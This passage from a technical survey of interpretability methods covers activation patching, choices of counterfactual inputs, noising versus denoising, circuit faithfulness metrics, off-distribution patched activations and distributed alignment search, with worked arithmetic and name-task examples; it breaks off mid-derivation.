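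Two sums can't differ in the carry with everything else fixed, because removing the carry from 17 + 25 means changing its digits. The autoencoder's theorem permits this in principle. Suppose a layer linearly encodes the two ones digits, $a_1$ and $b_1$, and the carry C. Some random pairs of sums differ only in $a_1$, some only in $b_1$, some in C and $a_1$, and some in C and $b_1$, which satisfies the theorem's condition on sets of concepts. Only the condition on amounts fails, because digits and carries are whole numbers.

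That failure is enough to give a wrong answer. If all digits are equally likely, $a_1$ and $b_1$ each differ between two random sums 90% of the time, and C differs 49.5% of the time, so the true description has 2.295 changes per pair on average. A wrong description replaces $a_1$ with $a_1 - 4C$ and $b_1$ with $b_1 - 4C$. Sums with a carry tend to have larger digits, so subtracting 4 from them makes more values coincide. Each new coordinate differs only 87.8% of the time, and the average drops to 2.251. The wrong description reconstructs every difference exactly and is sparser than the true one, so it also satisfies the limit on β.

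The third coordinate is still exactly C, so a researcher could always read the carry from it correctly. The mistake appears when she changes C from 1 to 0 while holding $a_1 - 4C$ and $b_1 - 4C$ fixed, because both digits then fall by 4. The corresponding steering vector would therefore change the digits along with the carry.

### What the patch adds

The patched pair can reveal this mistake. Suppose the base is 17 + 25, the source is 30 + 47, and the later layers compute the ones digit of the answer from $a_1$ and $b_1$ and add C to the tens. The high-level model predicts 32 after the swap. With the true coordinates, the swap changes $(a_1, b_1, C)$ from (7, 5, 1) to (7, 5, 0), and the network outputs 32. With the wrong coordinates, the swap also changes the digits, so the values become (3, 1, 0) and the network outputs 34.

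Only the output shows that the digits moved. The network normally computes the state (3, 1, 0) for 13 + 21, whereas (7, 5, 0) never occurs on ordinary inputs, because 7 + 5 always has a carry. A researcher who preferred swaps that lead to natural-looking activations would therefore have chosen the wrong coordinates.

The patch can expose the error only because the later layers use the digits stored at this layer. If they got the ones digits from somewhere else and used only C from this layer, both swaps would give 32. Both descriptions would then fit all the natural and patched pairs, even though changing the carry under one of them also changes two digits.

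## How does the choice of counterfactual input change the conclusion?

A patch can reveal a variable only if the base and source inputs give it different values. For example, 38 + 46 and 17 + 25 both have a carry, so a researcher who patched the carry from one into the other would see no change and might conclude that the patched entries don't matter. Papers on patching often call the ordinary input clean and the altered input counterfactual or corrupted.

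### One sentence, several sources

Much of the evidence comes from indirect-object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the recipient's name. For example, the correct completion of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". A researcher can alter this sentence in at least three ways.

- *Names exchanged.* "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" calls for "John". The answer has changed, and so has its position, from the first name to the second. Patching can expose components that track either.
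- *Names replaced.* "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to" calls for "Alice". The answer is still the first name, so patching can expose components that hold the names but not those that hold the position.
- *Sentence scrambled.* "To store a John when gave the and drink Mary to John went" has the same words but no longer calls for a name. Patching can expose anything that depends on word order, including the grammar and the expectation that a name comes next, without separating these.

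Heimersheim and Nanda list further variations for this task. They recommend narrow changes for exploring a network and broad ones for checking a finished hypothesis.

Suppose a simplified network stores the two names in order, works out whether the answer is in position 1 or 2, and looks up the name there. A component might hold the position, the pair of names or the final answer. The table shows what the network outputs for the original sentence after a patch replaces each of these, and therefore which possibilities each choice of counterfactual input leaves open.

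| Source | Position patched | Names patched | Finished answer patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John …, Mary gave … | John | Mary | John |
| When Alice and Bob …, Bob gave … | Mary | Alice | Alice |
| When John and Mary …, John gave … | John | John | Mary |

Patching from the first source input can't distinguish a component that holds the position from one that holds the answer. The second source can't distinguish the names from the answer, and the third can't distinguish the position from the names. Any two sources together distinguish all three. The third is easy to overlook because its correct answer is "Mary", as in the original sentence.

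### Noise or a different name

Causal tracing adds Gaussian noise to the key words instead of using a source sentence. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares this with substituting similar words.

Their first test used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They corrupted the landmark, either with noise or by substituting the other landmark in the pair, then restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the landmark's last token. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which fits the earlier claim by Meng and colleagues that the model recalls facts in such layers. With substitution, the peak hardly stood out. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with substitution. On some arithmetic tasks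 in GPT-J, however, substitution gave the sharper result.

The second test used 500 indirect-object sentences and GPT-2 small. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the giver, restored one attention head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Earlier work had found three "name mover" heads, which copy the answer to the output, and two "duplicate token" heads, which signal that a name has occurred before. When effects were measured by the probability of the right answer, substitution detected only one of these five heads, a name mover, and noise detected only one, a duplicate-token head. When they corrupted the first mention of both names instead, almost every method found all three name movers. They suggest that corrupting different words traces different information, as in the table above.

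Noise may also do more than remove information. On clean sentences, the name movers give 58% of their attention to the right name. After a substitution they attend to the new right name in the same way, but after noise they give 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers brought back the full logit difference after substitution, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this tentative evidence that noise breaks the mechanism they want to study, and recommend substitution wherever possible. Noise is also less suitable for finding variables, because a high-level model predicts what should happen if "John" becomes "Mary", but not if the name becomes random numbers.

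The source input also limits how far a metric can move. Two heads in this circuit lower the probability of the right answer. With names exchanged, the corrupted run gave that answer a probability of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could reduce it by 0.03 at most, and the probability metric detected only one of the two. With three unrelated names in the source, the probability was 0.0005 and the metric detected neither head. The logit difference, which can go below zero, still revealed both.

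The amount of noise also affects the results. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) varied it from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small and searched for the connections that mattered at each level. The results were most erratic at around 0.2. They conclude that the amount of noise helps define the question being tested, since the components that respond to a small disturbance may differ from those that respond to a large one.

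### An average over which sentences?

Mean ablation raises the same issue because the mean depends on which inputs are averaged. In 2022, Wang and colleagues mapped the indirect-object circuit (a circuit is a part of the network that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour). They took their means from sentences with three different names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". These sentences use the same templates as the originals, so the means preserve the information that a name comes next but remove which name it is. When the researchers set everything outside the circuit to these means, the network kept 87% of its logit difference between the right and wrong names.

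Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recomputed this score, called faithfulness, with small changes to the method.

- Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised it substantially. With ablation limited to the word positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%.
- Replacing means with activations from single three-name sentences lowered it, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole components.
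- Ablating at every word position also lowered it.
- Taking the mean over more reference sentences raised it.
- Averaging the percentages for individual sentences, instead of dividing one average by another, raised it as well.

Some of these variants gave scores above 100% or below 0%, and Miller and colleagues argue that Wang and colleagues might have arrived at a different circuit if they had seen such scores. Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied widely between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, and took this as a sign that the circuit is faithful only on average.

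Later work makes the extreme scores look less serious. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) uses a similar ratio: the change in the circuit's output between clean and corrupted input, divided by the same change in the full model's output. If the full model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the ratio is 2,100%, although the two changes differ by only 0.2. In the paper's experiments, the worst scores tended to come from sentences where the corruption barely changed the full model's output. Small denominators probably also explain at least some of the extreme values that Miller and colleagues found, but not the effects of changing the ablation.

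The clearest evidence for those effects comes from networks whose workings are known in advance. Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers whose weights a compiler had generated from short programs. One program computes, at each position in a text, the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection from the input to an attention head carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every text, so patching this connection from another text has no effect, but zero ablation erases the positions and makes the output wrong.

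An earlier study had counted the connection as part of the true circuit and gave three search algorithms lower scores for missing it. But all three used patches from other inputs, which can't reveal the connection. When Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit using the same kind of patch, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly. So even someone who knows the program completely can't determine its circuit without also choosing the replacement values.

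### Circuits that change with the data

Patching every connection in a large model separately takes too long, so researchers estimate the effects from gradients. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in a connection's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. EAP-IG refines this by averaging the gradient over several steps between the clean and corrupted inputs. Researchers then average the scores over a dataset and keep the highest-scoring connections.

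To test how stable the results are, Méloux and colleagues computed exact patching effects in GPT-2 small and found that a connection's effect varied between inputs with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. They then redrew each dataset 100 times, ran EAP-IG on each version, and compared the resulting circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. Across three models and three tasks, the index averaged 0.56 for the redrawn datasets. It was 0.79 for new data from the same generator and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts.

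The circuit found also depended on the method's settings. On the task of naming a year later than a given one, one version of EAP-IG found 28 connections in a Llama model with about a billion parameters. Using activations from corrupted prompts instead of mean activations gave 16 connections, and the reported overlap implies that all of them were among the 28. Also combining the scores by their median instead of their sum gave 10 connections, only 3 of which were among the 28. Each of the three circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs, so this measure does not favor any of them.

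Some of this instability comes from the approximation. Wu and colleagues prove that EAP-IG can rank connections in the wrong order even in a network that just adds their contributions. Suppose an input x moves from 0 to 1. One connection carries x², which the output squares, and another carries x, which the output multiplies by 0.9. Patching the first back to its starting value changes the output by 1, and patching the second changes it by 0.9. EAP-IG scores them at 0.67 and 0.9 because it weights every step equally, although the first connection's activation changes mostly towards the end. Wu and colleagues propose CEAP, which weights each step by how much the activation changes in it and gives scores of 1 and 0.9. In their tests on samples of 1,000 sentences, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

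Circuits also vary with the sentence template, and CEAP doesn't remove this variation. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for individual sentences in a subject-verb agreement task fell into two groups according to template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates. Because the number of possible templates is unlimited, they doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task.

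This seems to conflict with the high overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues report for paraphrases. But they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which could hide differences between sentences, and they didn't paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts.

Low overlap between circuits may also be weak evidence about how the network works. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) copy a word from earlier in a sequence. They drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data, plus a mixed control, and searched for a circuit three times for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits for different bands looked different, and those for rare words were larger. Yet the connections found for only one band also improved performance on the others. In all but the smallest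 model, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance, and interchange interventions showed that the bands' internal representations were interchangeable.

Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization. To check that their tests could detect real specialization, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. The tests detected the difference. They could still have missed very small differences between the bands, since the copying tests could reliably detect only accuracy gaps of at least about 1 to 3 percentage points.

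Wu and colleagues therefore need more than low overlap to show that a model uses different algorithms for different templates. They describe one sentence in which patching a circuit chosen to encourage plural verbs encouraged singular ones instead, which is the right kind of evidence but only a single case. Makou and colleagues varied word frequency rather than templates, so their result doesn't settle the question either. Testing many circuits on templates other than their own would settle it.

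They also found that keeping all of a selected component's outgoing connections, rather than only the selected ones, could raise a circuit's accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. In the indirect-object circuit, however, Miller and colleagues found that keeping only the selected connections gave higher scores. The extra connections may help in some circuits and hurt in others, especially where some heads make the right answer less likely.

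### Noising and denoising

A researcher can also swap the roles of the two inputs. In noising, she runs the clean input and inserts corrupted activations to see which ones break the behaviour. In denoising, she runs the corrupted input and inserts clean activations to see which ones restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why the two methods aren't symmetric, using an example in which two components, A and B, feed an AND gate or an OR gate.

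Let A and B both be 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and let neither affect the other.

| A, B | How she gets there | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | clean run | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | noise A, or denoise B | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | noise B, or denoise A | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | corrupted run | 0 | 0 |

Noising A and denoising B lead to the same state and therefore the same output, but noising compares that output with the clean run and denoising compares it with the corrupted run. With an AND gate the output is 0, which differs from the clean run but not from the corrupted run, so noising finds both components and denoising finds neither. With an OR gate the output is 1, so denoising finds both and noising finds neither.

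The result can also depend on which part of the input the researcher corrupts. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, a made-up network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words. Denoising the head alone restores "Prize" if a random word replaced only "Nobel", but not if random words replaced both, because "Peace" is still missing. Denoising the neuron works in both cases, since its clean activation already reflects both words.

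*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining noising and denoising. Besides AND and OR gates, it includes adders, in which each component contributes its own share, so both methods detect them. A connection belongs to an AND gate if only noising detects it, to an OR gate if only denoising does, and to an adder if both do.

A network can have more than one smallest faithful circuit. Such a circuit needs every connection into each AND gate and adder, but only one connection into each OR gate, and any one will do. A network with ten OR gates of two connections each would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally small and equally faithful circuits.

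Chen and colleagues assume in their analysis of the combined method that each gate feeds the output directly, and the method can fail when that isn't true. For example, a network might output 1 if A and B are both 1, or if D and E are both 1. Noising any one of the four leaves the other pair intact, and denoising any one leaves both pairs incomplete, so no single patch changes the output. With two or three components, single patches in both directions and the two unpatched runs cover every combination of clean and corrupted values. With four, they cover only 10 of 16, and the combinations that reveal this network's structure are among the other six.

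### Two causes that each suffice

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) traces the problem with OR gates to overdetermination, a familiar difficulty in philosophy. On a counterfactual theory of causation, C causes E if E wouldn't have happened without C. But if Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and the rocks hit it at the same moment, either rock alone would have broken it. The theory therefore implies that neither throw broke the bottle.

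This can also happen without an exact OR gate. Suppose two neurons each add 3 to the input of a third, whose activation is a logistic function that levels off at 1. The third neuron's activation is 0.998 when both are active, 0.953 when one is, and 0.5 when neither is. Removing either neuron lowers it by only 0.045, but removing both lowers it by 0.498. A researcher who keeps only components with an individual effect above 0.1 would discard both. Denoising would find them, because activating either one in the corrupted run raises the third neuron's activation by 0.453.

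In a related case, preemption, one cause stops the other from acting. Suzy's rock hits the bottle first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. Some attention heads in language models are similar backups that become active only when a researcher ablates the main heads. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this kind of backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the main component was still detectable but looked less important than it was.

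Mueller suggests several remedies.

- Test each component in both directions, ablating it where it is active and activating it where it isn't.
- For preemption, ablate the components already found and search again.
- Patch sets of components. Testing every set is impossible in a large network, so he suggests a greedy search, which builds a set up one step at a time.
- Use more varied inputs. If one neuron responds to geographical terms and another to political ones, and both help to predict country names, they may look redundant on questions that contain both kinds of term. Questions with only one kind would separate them.
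- Build small networks with known redundancy, and use them to develop better methods.

Mueller argues that missing even a few components could make the findings biased as well as incomplete, because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. He concedes that nobody had yet shown true overdetermination in a large language model. Components that push towards the same output usually add to each other's effects, so each of them can be detected. Preemption is better documented, so the best-supported remedy is to search again after each ablation.

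### One equivalence class for each set of pairs

These results fit the definition of identifiability given at the start. Let D be the set of base and source pairs that a researcher uses, and let $y_H(x_b, x_s)$ be the output that hypothesis H predicts for a given patch. Two hypotheses are equivalent for her if

$$y_H(x_b, x_s) = y_{H'}(x_b, x_s) \quad \text{for every } (x_b, x_s) \in D$$

Adding input pairs can separate hypotheses that were equivalent on the original pairs, but any hypotheses that were already separated stay separated. Replacing the original pairs with a different set can separate some hypotheses and make others equivalent.

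Two studies can therefore get different results for the same component without either being wrong. If the component holds only the position of the answer, a study that exchanges the giver's name will find that patching the component has an effect, and a study that replaces all the names will find that it doesn't. These results conflict only if both studies make claims about the component in general, rather than about the pairs they tested. Together, the results are more informative than either alone, because position is the only one of the three possibilities in the first table that fits both. The replacement value and the direction of the patch define classes in the same way, as the compiled program and the gates show.

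Some disagreements have other causes. Méloux and colleagues distinguish non-identifiability, which would remain with unlimited data, from instability, which may come from small samples or rough approximations. The instability they measured is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it, and the improvement with CEAP suggests that some of the instability was avoidable. Makou and colleagues offer better evidence for an equivalence class of valid circuits, since their circuits differed between searches but worked equally well. They suggest that each search draws one member of this class.

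Closely matched inputs don't always rule out the most hypotheses about what the patched entries hold. To test for the carry in the base input 17 + 25, a researcher might choose 31 + 21 as the source, because both answers end in 2 and only the base has a carry. If the patched entries hold the carry, the network should output 32. But they might hold the sum of the ones digits, which later layers use to work out both the carry and the last digit of the answer. That sum is 12 in the base and 2 in the source, so the network should again output 32. The less closely matched source 30 + 47 can distinguish the two hypotheses, because its ones digits add up to 7. The network should then output 32 if the entries hold the carry and 37 if they hold the sum.

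## Can the network reach the states that patching creates?

The theorems on interventions assume that the same injective mixing function g produces the data before and after an intervention. Every picture of two balls that Ahuja and colleagues use therefore corresponds to exactly one set of latent values. A patched activation, however, may lie outside the image of g, the set of everything g can produce. If it does, no latent values correspond to it, and the question of which variable the patch changed has no answer.

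In the two-variable network, one patch gave the activation (0, 1), which decodes to (0.5, −0.5). That decoding uses the formula $z_1 = (h_1 + h_2)/2$, which was known to hold only for the four activations that the network produces in ordinary runs. Squaring the right-hand side gives a formula that fits those four equally well, because $z_1$ is always 0 or 1 there, but it assigns 0.25 to the patched activation instead of 0.5.

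A literal requirement that some prompt produce the edited state would exclude almost every edit. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that adding a steering vector to a language model's activations almost surely creates a state that no prompt produces. Prompts are countable, so their activations are a countable set of points in a continuous space. The proof treats the squared distance between a steered activation and another prompt's activation as a function of the model's weights. This function is so smooth that it equals zero either everywhere or only for a set of weights with probability zero. Even if someone picks a vector that makes the two activations match at one token, they almost surely differ at the next.

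Under this argument, even a shift far too small to affect the output counts as unreachable. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered activations come to natural ones. For practical purposes, an activation is off-support if it lies more than some tolerance outside the region that natural activations fill.

### Patching out of a disc

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show how easily a patch leaves such a region. Suppose a layer has two activations, and its natural states fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Let the source be c + u and the base c + v, where neither u nor v is longer than r. Patching the first activation gives $c + (u_1, v_2)$, whose squared distance from the centre is

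$$u_1^2 + v_2^2$$

This can exceed r², because u₁ and v₂ come from different points. In the worst case, u = (r, 0) and v = (0, r), and the patched state lies √2·r from the center. If both points are drawn uniformly from the disc, about 9% of patched states fall outside it.

The general theorem is that patching never leaves a region only if the region contains every combination of the values that its activations take separately. We can build any such combination by starting with a natural state that has the first value, patching in the second value from a state that has it, and continuing through the list. If no patch leaves the region, the final combination must belong to it. Among convex regions, which have no dents or holes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. Grant and colleagues sometimes omit the word "convex" when they state this result, but it is needed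 because a grid of separate points also meets the condition.

Whether patching can create a state the network never reaches therefore depends on the choice of axes. The four states of the two-variable network are the corners of a tilted square, so patching $h_1$ or $h_2$ can produce a state outside the set. In the coordinates $z_1$ and $z_2$, they are the corners of an upright square, so swapping either coordinate always produces one of the four states. The right alignment map solves the problem here because every combination of the two variables occurs naturally. It doesn't solve the problem for addition, where no input combines the ones digits 7 and 5 with the absence of a carry.

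### Three methods measured

Grant and colleagues tested three common operations on language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

- *Mean-difference patching* adds the difference between the average activations of two conditions. They used 100 contexts and four token positions at each layer.
- *Sparse autoencoder reconstruction* replaces an activation with the autoencoder's approximation of it. They compared 2,000 reconstructed vectors with natural ones.
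- *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) trains an alignment map to maximise interchange intervention accuracy. They compared 1,000 vectors after swaps with natural ones.

Grant and colleagues mainly used the earth mover's distance to compare the altered activations with a natural sample. This is roughly the smallest average distance that the points of one sample must travel to turn it into the other. Two natural samples also differ a little, so they needed a baseline. Each altered activation is meant to stand in for a natural one, such as the activation that the autoencoder tried to rebuild, and the baseline was the distance between these natural counterparts and the original natural sample. For all three methods, the altered activations were farther from the natural sample than this baseline. Grant and colleagues don't conclude that the methods or their findings are wrong, because the distance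 alone isn't enough to tell whether the later layers respond to the difference.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

If the next layer multiplies h by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

and adding v changes nothing in that layer's result, however far it moves h. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless. The same applies to any direction that all later computation ignores.

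They also describe a harmless case in which the patched variable does matter. Suppose later layers use only the sign of a variable b, and b is about 1 when another variable a is low and about 3 when a is high. Patching b from a low-a input into a high-a input leaves a high but sets b to about 1, a combination that never occurs naturally. The output stays the same, as it should, because b is still positive.

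Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being tested. A change that cancels out before the output may still alter an intermediate layer, which would mislead a researcher studying that layer.

Pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct an example with four activations and three units:

$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
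$$u_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The network answers "A" if the three units sum to more than 0, and "B" otherwise. Each answer has two natural activations. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the two class averages, d = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the B activations.

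| State | h | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
| A₂ | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
| B₁ | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| B₂ | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| B₁ + d | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |
| B₂ + d | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |

Both patches produce the expected answer, but B₁ + d does so entirely through u₃, which is 0 for every natural input. Its success is therefore no evidence about how the network normally recognises A.

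Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched state to the nearest average of natural A states. The answer for B₁ + d then goes back to "B", which they take as confirmation that divergence had caused the change. The example doesn't quite support this, because the correction also undoes the patch on B₂, which had worked through u₁, just as A₁ does. An average of natural states can itself be a state that the network never reaches. Here the nearest average for both patched states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), exactly halfway between A₁ and A₂, and the network answers "B" there.

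A hidden pathway may also have no visible effect until the context changes. In a version of the network extended with a third answer, C, and a context variable, the patched B₁ gives "A" when the context variable is 0.5 and "C" when it is 0.9. No natural state gives "C" at either value. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change and point out that nobody can test every context.

### Distance is a poor warning sign

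*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' answers, tries to sort patches automatically. It flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance from natural activations exceeds 2. This distance is measured in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between activation dimensions. The library labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference, and harmless otherwise.

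Both steps are doubtful. In a 100-dimensional Gaussian, a typical natural point already has a distance of about 10, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly everything. We also can't tell how an effect came about from its size, so the patch on B₂ above would count as pernicious merely because its effect was large.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested such warning signs against known answers. They added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway responded only when a signal exceeded its highest value on the test prompts, so the models' normal behaviour did not change. Switching the pathways off showed which successful interventions had depended on them.

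Liu and Chen scored each measure by how often it ranks a success through a planted pathway above a genuine one, where guessing would score 0.5. On a task about "he" and "she", distance to the nearest natural activation and distance from a surface fitted through neighbouring activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so successes through the planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine ones did. On subject-verb agreement, neither measure scored above 0.62. They suggest that a small change in activations can flip the model's decision through a planted pathway, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change.

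Their alternative limits each neuron in the later layers to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. It scored 0.82 or higher when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, though these are the cases it was built for. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Moving the later activations towards nearby natural ones before limiting them raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most of those settings.

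In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range neurons, except in one of the four models, where the share was higher for trained searches that Liu and Chen had barred from the most likely directions. This is reassuring only about hidden pathways that use out-of-range neurons. In the models with planted pathways, the same check caught at least 80% of misleading successes that involved such neurons, but at most 2.6% of those that involved unusual combinations.

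### Training the map to stay close

Grant and colleagues try to prevent divergence with the counterfactual latent loss, an extra term in the training of the alignment map.

1. Swap a variable between base and source as usual, which gives the altered activation $\hat h$.
2. Use the high-level model to work out which value every variable should have after the swap.
3. Collect natural inputs that have exactly these values, and average their activations. This average is the counterfactual latent vector, $h_{CL}$.
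4. Penalise the difference between the two vectors in distance and direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\hat h - h_{CL}\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{CL})$$

5. Multiply this by a weight ε, add it to the usual loss for matching the predicted output, and adjust the alignment map. The network's own weights stay fixed.

In a model with 7 billion parameters, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. The task involved continuous quantities, so few inputs in the dataset had exactly the right values, and Grant and colleagues had to generate a suitable input for each swap.

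They also tested a modified loss, which compares only the coordinates assigned to each variable, on artificial activations with two known features and 16 dimensions of noise. They used it without the output-matching loss. The earth mover's distance along the two features was 0.007, versus 0.032 for ordinary DAS, while accuracy on held-out classes was nearly the same, at 99.9% and 99.7%. The benefit was clearer when they trained a map on closely spaced classes and tested it on widely spaced ones, or the reverse. Across 30 trained maps, accuracy on the new classes was about 3.4 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in distance. But the 30 maps came from only three kinds of training, which may differ in other ways that affect accuracy.

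Grant and colleagues say that a smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways. The loss could also favour the wrong variable. Removing the carry from 17 + 25 requires values that no natural sum has. If the researcher specifies only "no carry", $h_{CL}$ becomes the average over all sums without a carry, whose ones digits average 3. The original loss then rewards a map that lowers the digits along with the carry, like the wrong description found by the sparse shift autoencoder. The modified loss would neither reward nor penalise that map.

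### New combinations and new values

One could object that an informative intervention has to break natural correlations. If a patch always changed two variables together, we couldn't tell which of them the network uses. The theorems also rely on breaking correlations, as when an intervention removes the first ball's influence on the second.

This objection justifies only new combinations of values that each occur naturally. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, study such combinations with pictures of two balls at various heights. No training picture shows both balls in the upper half, though each ball appears there in some pictures. If every picture is the sum of one image per ball, and some further conditions hold, a model that rebuilds the training pictures from such sums also draws the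 missing combinations correctly. The guarantee doesn't extend to heights at which a ball never appeared. Lachapelle and colleagues stress that finding the right variables isn't enough, because without a restriction such as additivity, two models can agree on all the training pictures and disagree about the missing ones. Some combinations may also be impossible in the world pictured.

The theorems on interventions differ in which interventions they allow. Ahuja and colleagues' polynomial theorem allows both new combinations and new values, since it assumes that the same polynomial g produces the data from them. Proofs that compare densities allow an intervention to make a rare combination common, but not to create one that had zero probability before, because the log-ratio would be undefined. No theorem covers data outside the image of g.

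The state "7, 5, no carry" is a new combination, and additivity would give it a definite meaning. Suppose a layer's activation is a sum of separate contributions from each digit and the carry. A researcher could then calculate the missing state from three sums that have no carry:

$$h(17 + 20) + h(10 + 25) - h(10 + 20)$$

The contributions of the zeros cancel, leaving those of the digits in 17 and 25 and of "no carry". She can check the assumption on 13 + 24, where the same calculation should reproduce the network's actual activation. This calculation isn't possible for the half-values in the two-variable network, because no input gives $z_1$ the value 0.5, so there are no natural activations from which to work out what that state should look like.

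## Can a linear search find a variable the network does not use?

The standard way to train an alignment map is distributed alignment search. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a faster alternative to trying every possible alignment.

### Training an intervention

Before the search starts, the researcher chooses a high-level model, one of its variables, a layer of the network and a number of coordinates, k.

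1. *Rotation.* A matrix R, random at first, rotates the base and source activations into new coordinates.
2. *Swap.* The algorithm overwrites the first k of the base's new coordinates with the source's.
3. *Return.* It rotates the result back, and the network computes its output from there.
4. *Training.* It compares this output with the high-level model's prediction and adjusts R by gradient descent to make the predicted output more probable. The network's weights stay fixed.
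5. *Evaluation.* After many such rounds, the researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that played no part in the training.

If k is 1, only the first row of R matters. This is a vector v of length 1, and the swap becomes

$$\tilde h = h_b + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b)\,v$$

The intervention moves the base activation along v until it matches the source activation in that direction. Choosing k, the number of coordinates to swap, used to take trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant that learns k along with the rotation.

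On the hierarchical equality task, the search found a rotation with 100% accuracy. It did equally well on a second task, in which a language model reads two sentences that differ in one word, such as "dog" and "mammal", and decides whether the first implies the second. The high-level model for this task had a variable for whether one word implies the other. But Geiger and colleagues could split the coordinates that the search had assigned to this variable into a representation of the first word and a representation of the second. Replacing both words with those from another input also replaces the relation between them, so the network gives the predicted output whether it represents the relation or only the words. The researchers found no such split in the equality network.

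An ordinary patch can easily fail, because the researcher chooses the entries before seeing whether the output matches. Distributed alignment search tries many interventions and keeps the one that matches best, so its accuracy partly reflects how well the training went. Testing on new pairs shows that the map hasn't just memorised the old ones, but not that the network itself uses the pathway. A pathway that carries a signal only during interventions may work just as well on new sentences.

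### A signal from one direction and an effect from another

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how such a pathway can arise. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is −1 for one kind of input and 1 for the other, but the later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for every input, though the later layers would respond if it were nonzero. The paper calls the first direction disconnected and the second dormant.

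Patching either activation alone does nothing. The first can change from −1 to 1, but nothing reads it, and the second is 0 in both runs. Now let v be an equal mixture of the two, (1, 1)/√2, with base (−1, 0) and source (1, 0). The two lie √2 apart along v, so

$$\tilde h = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

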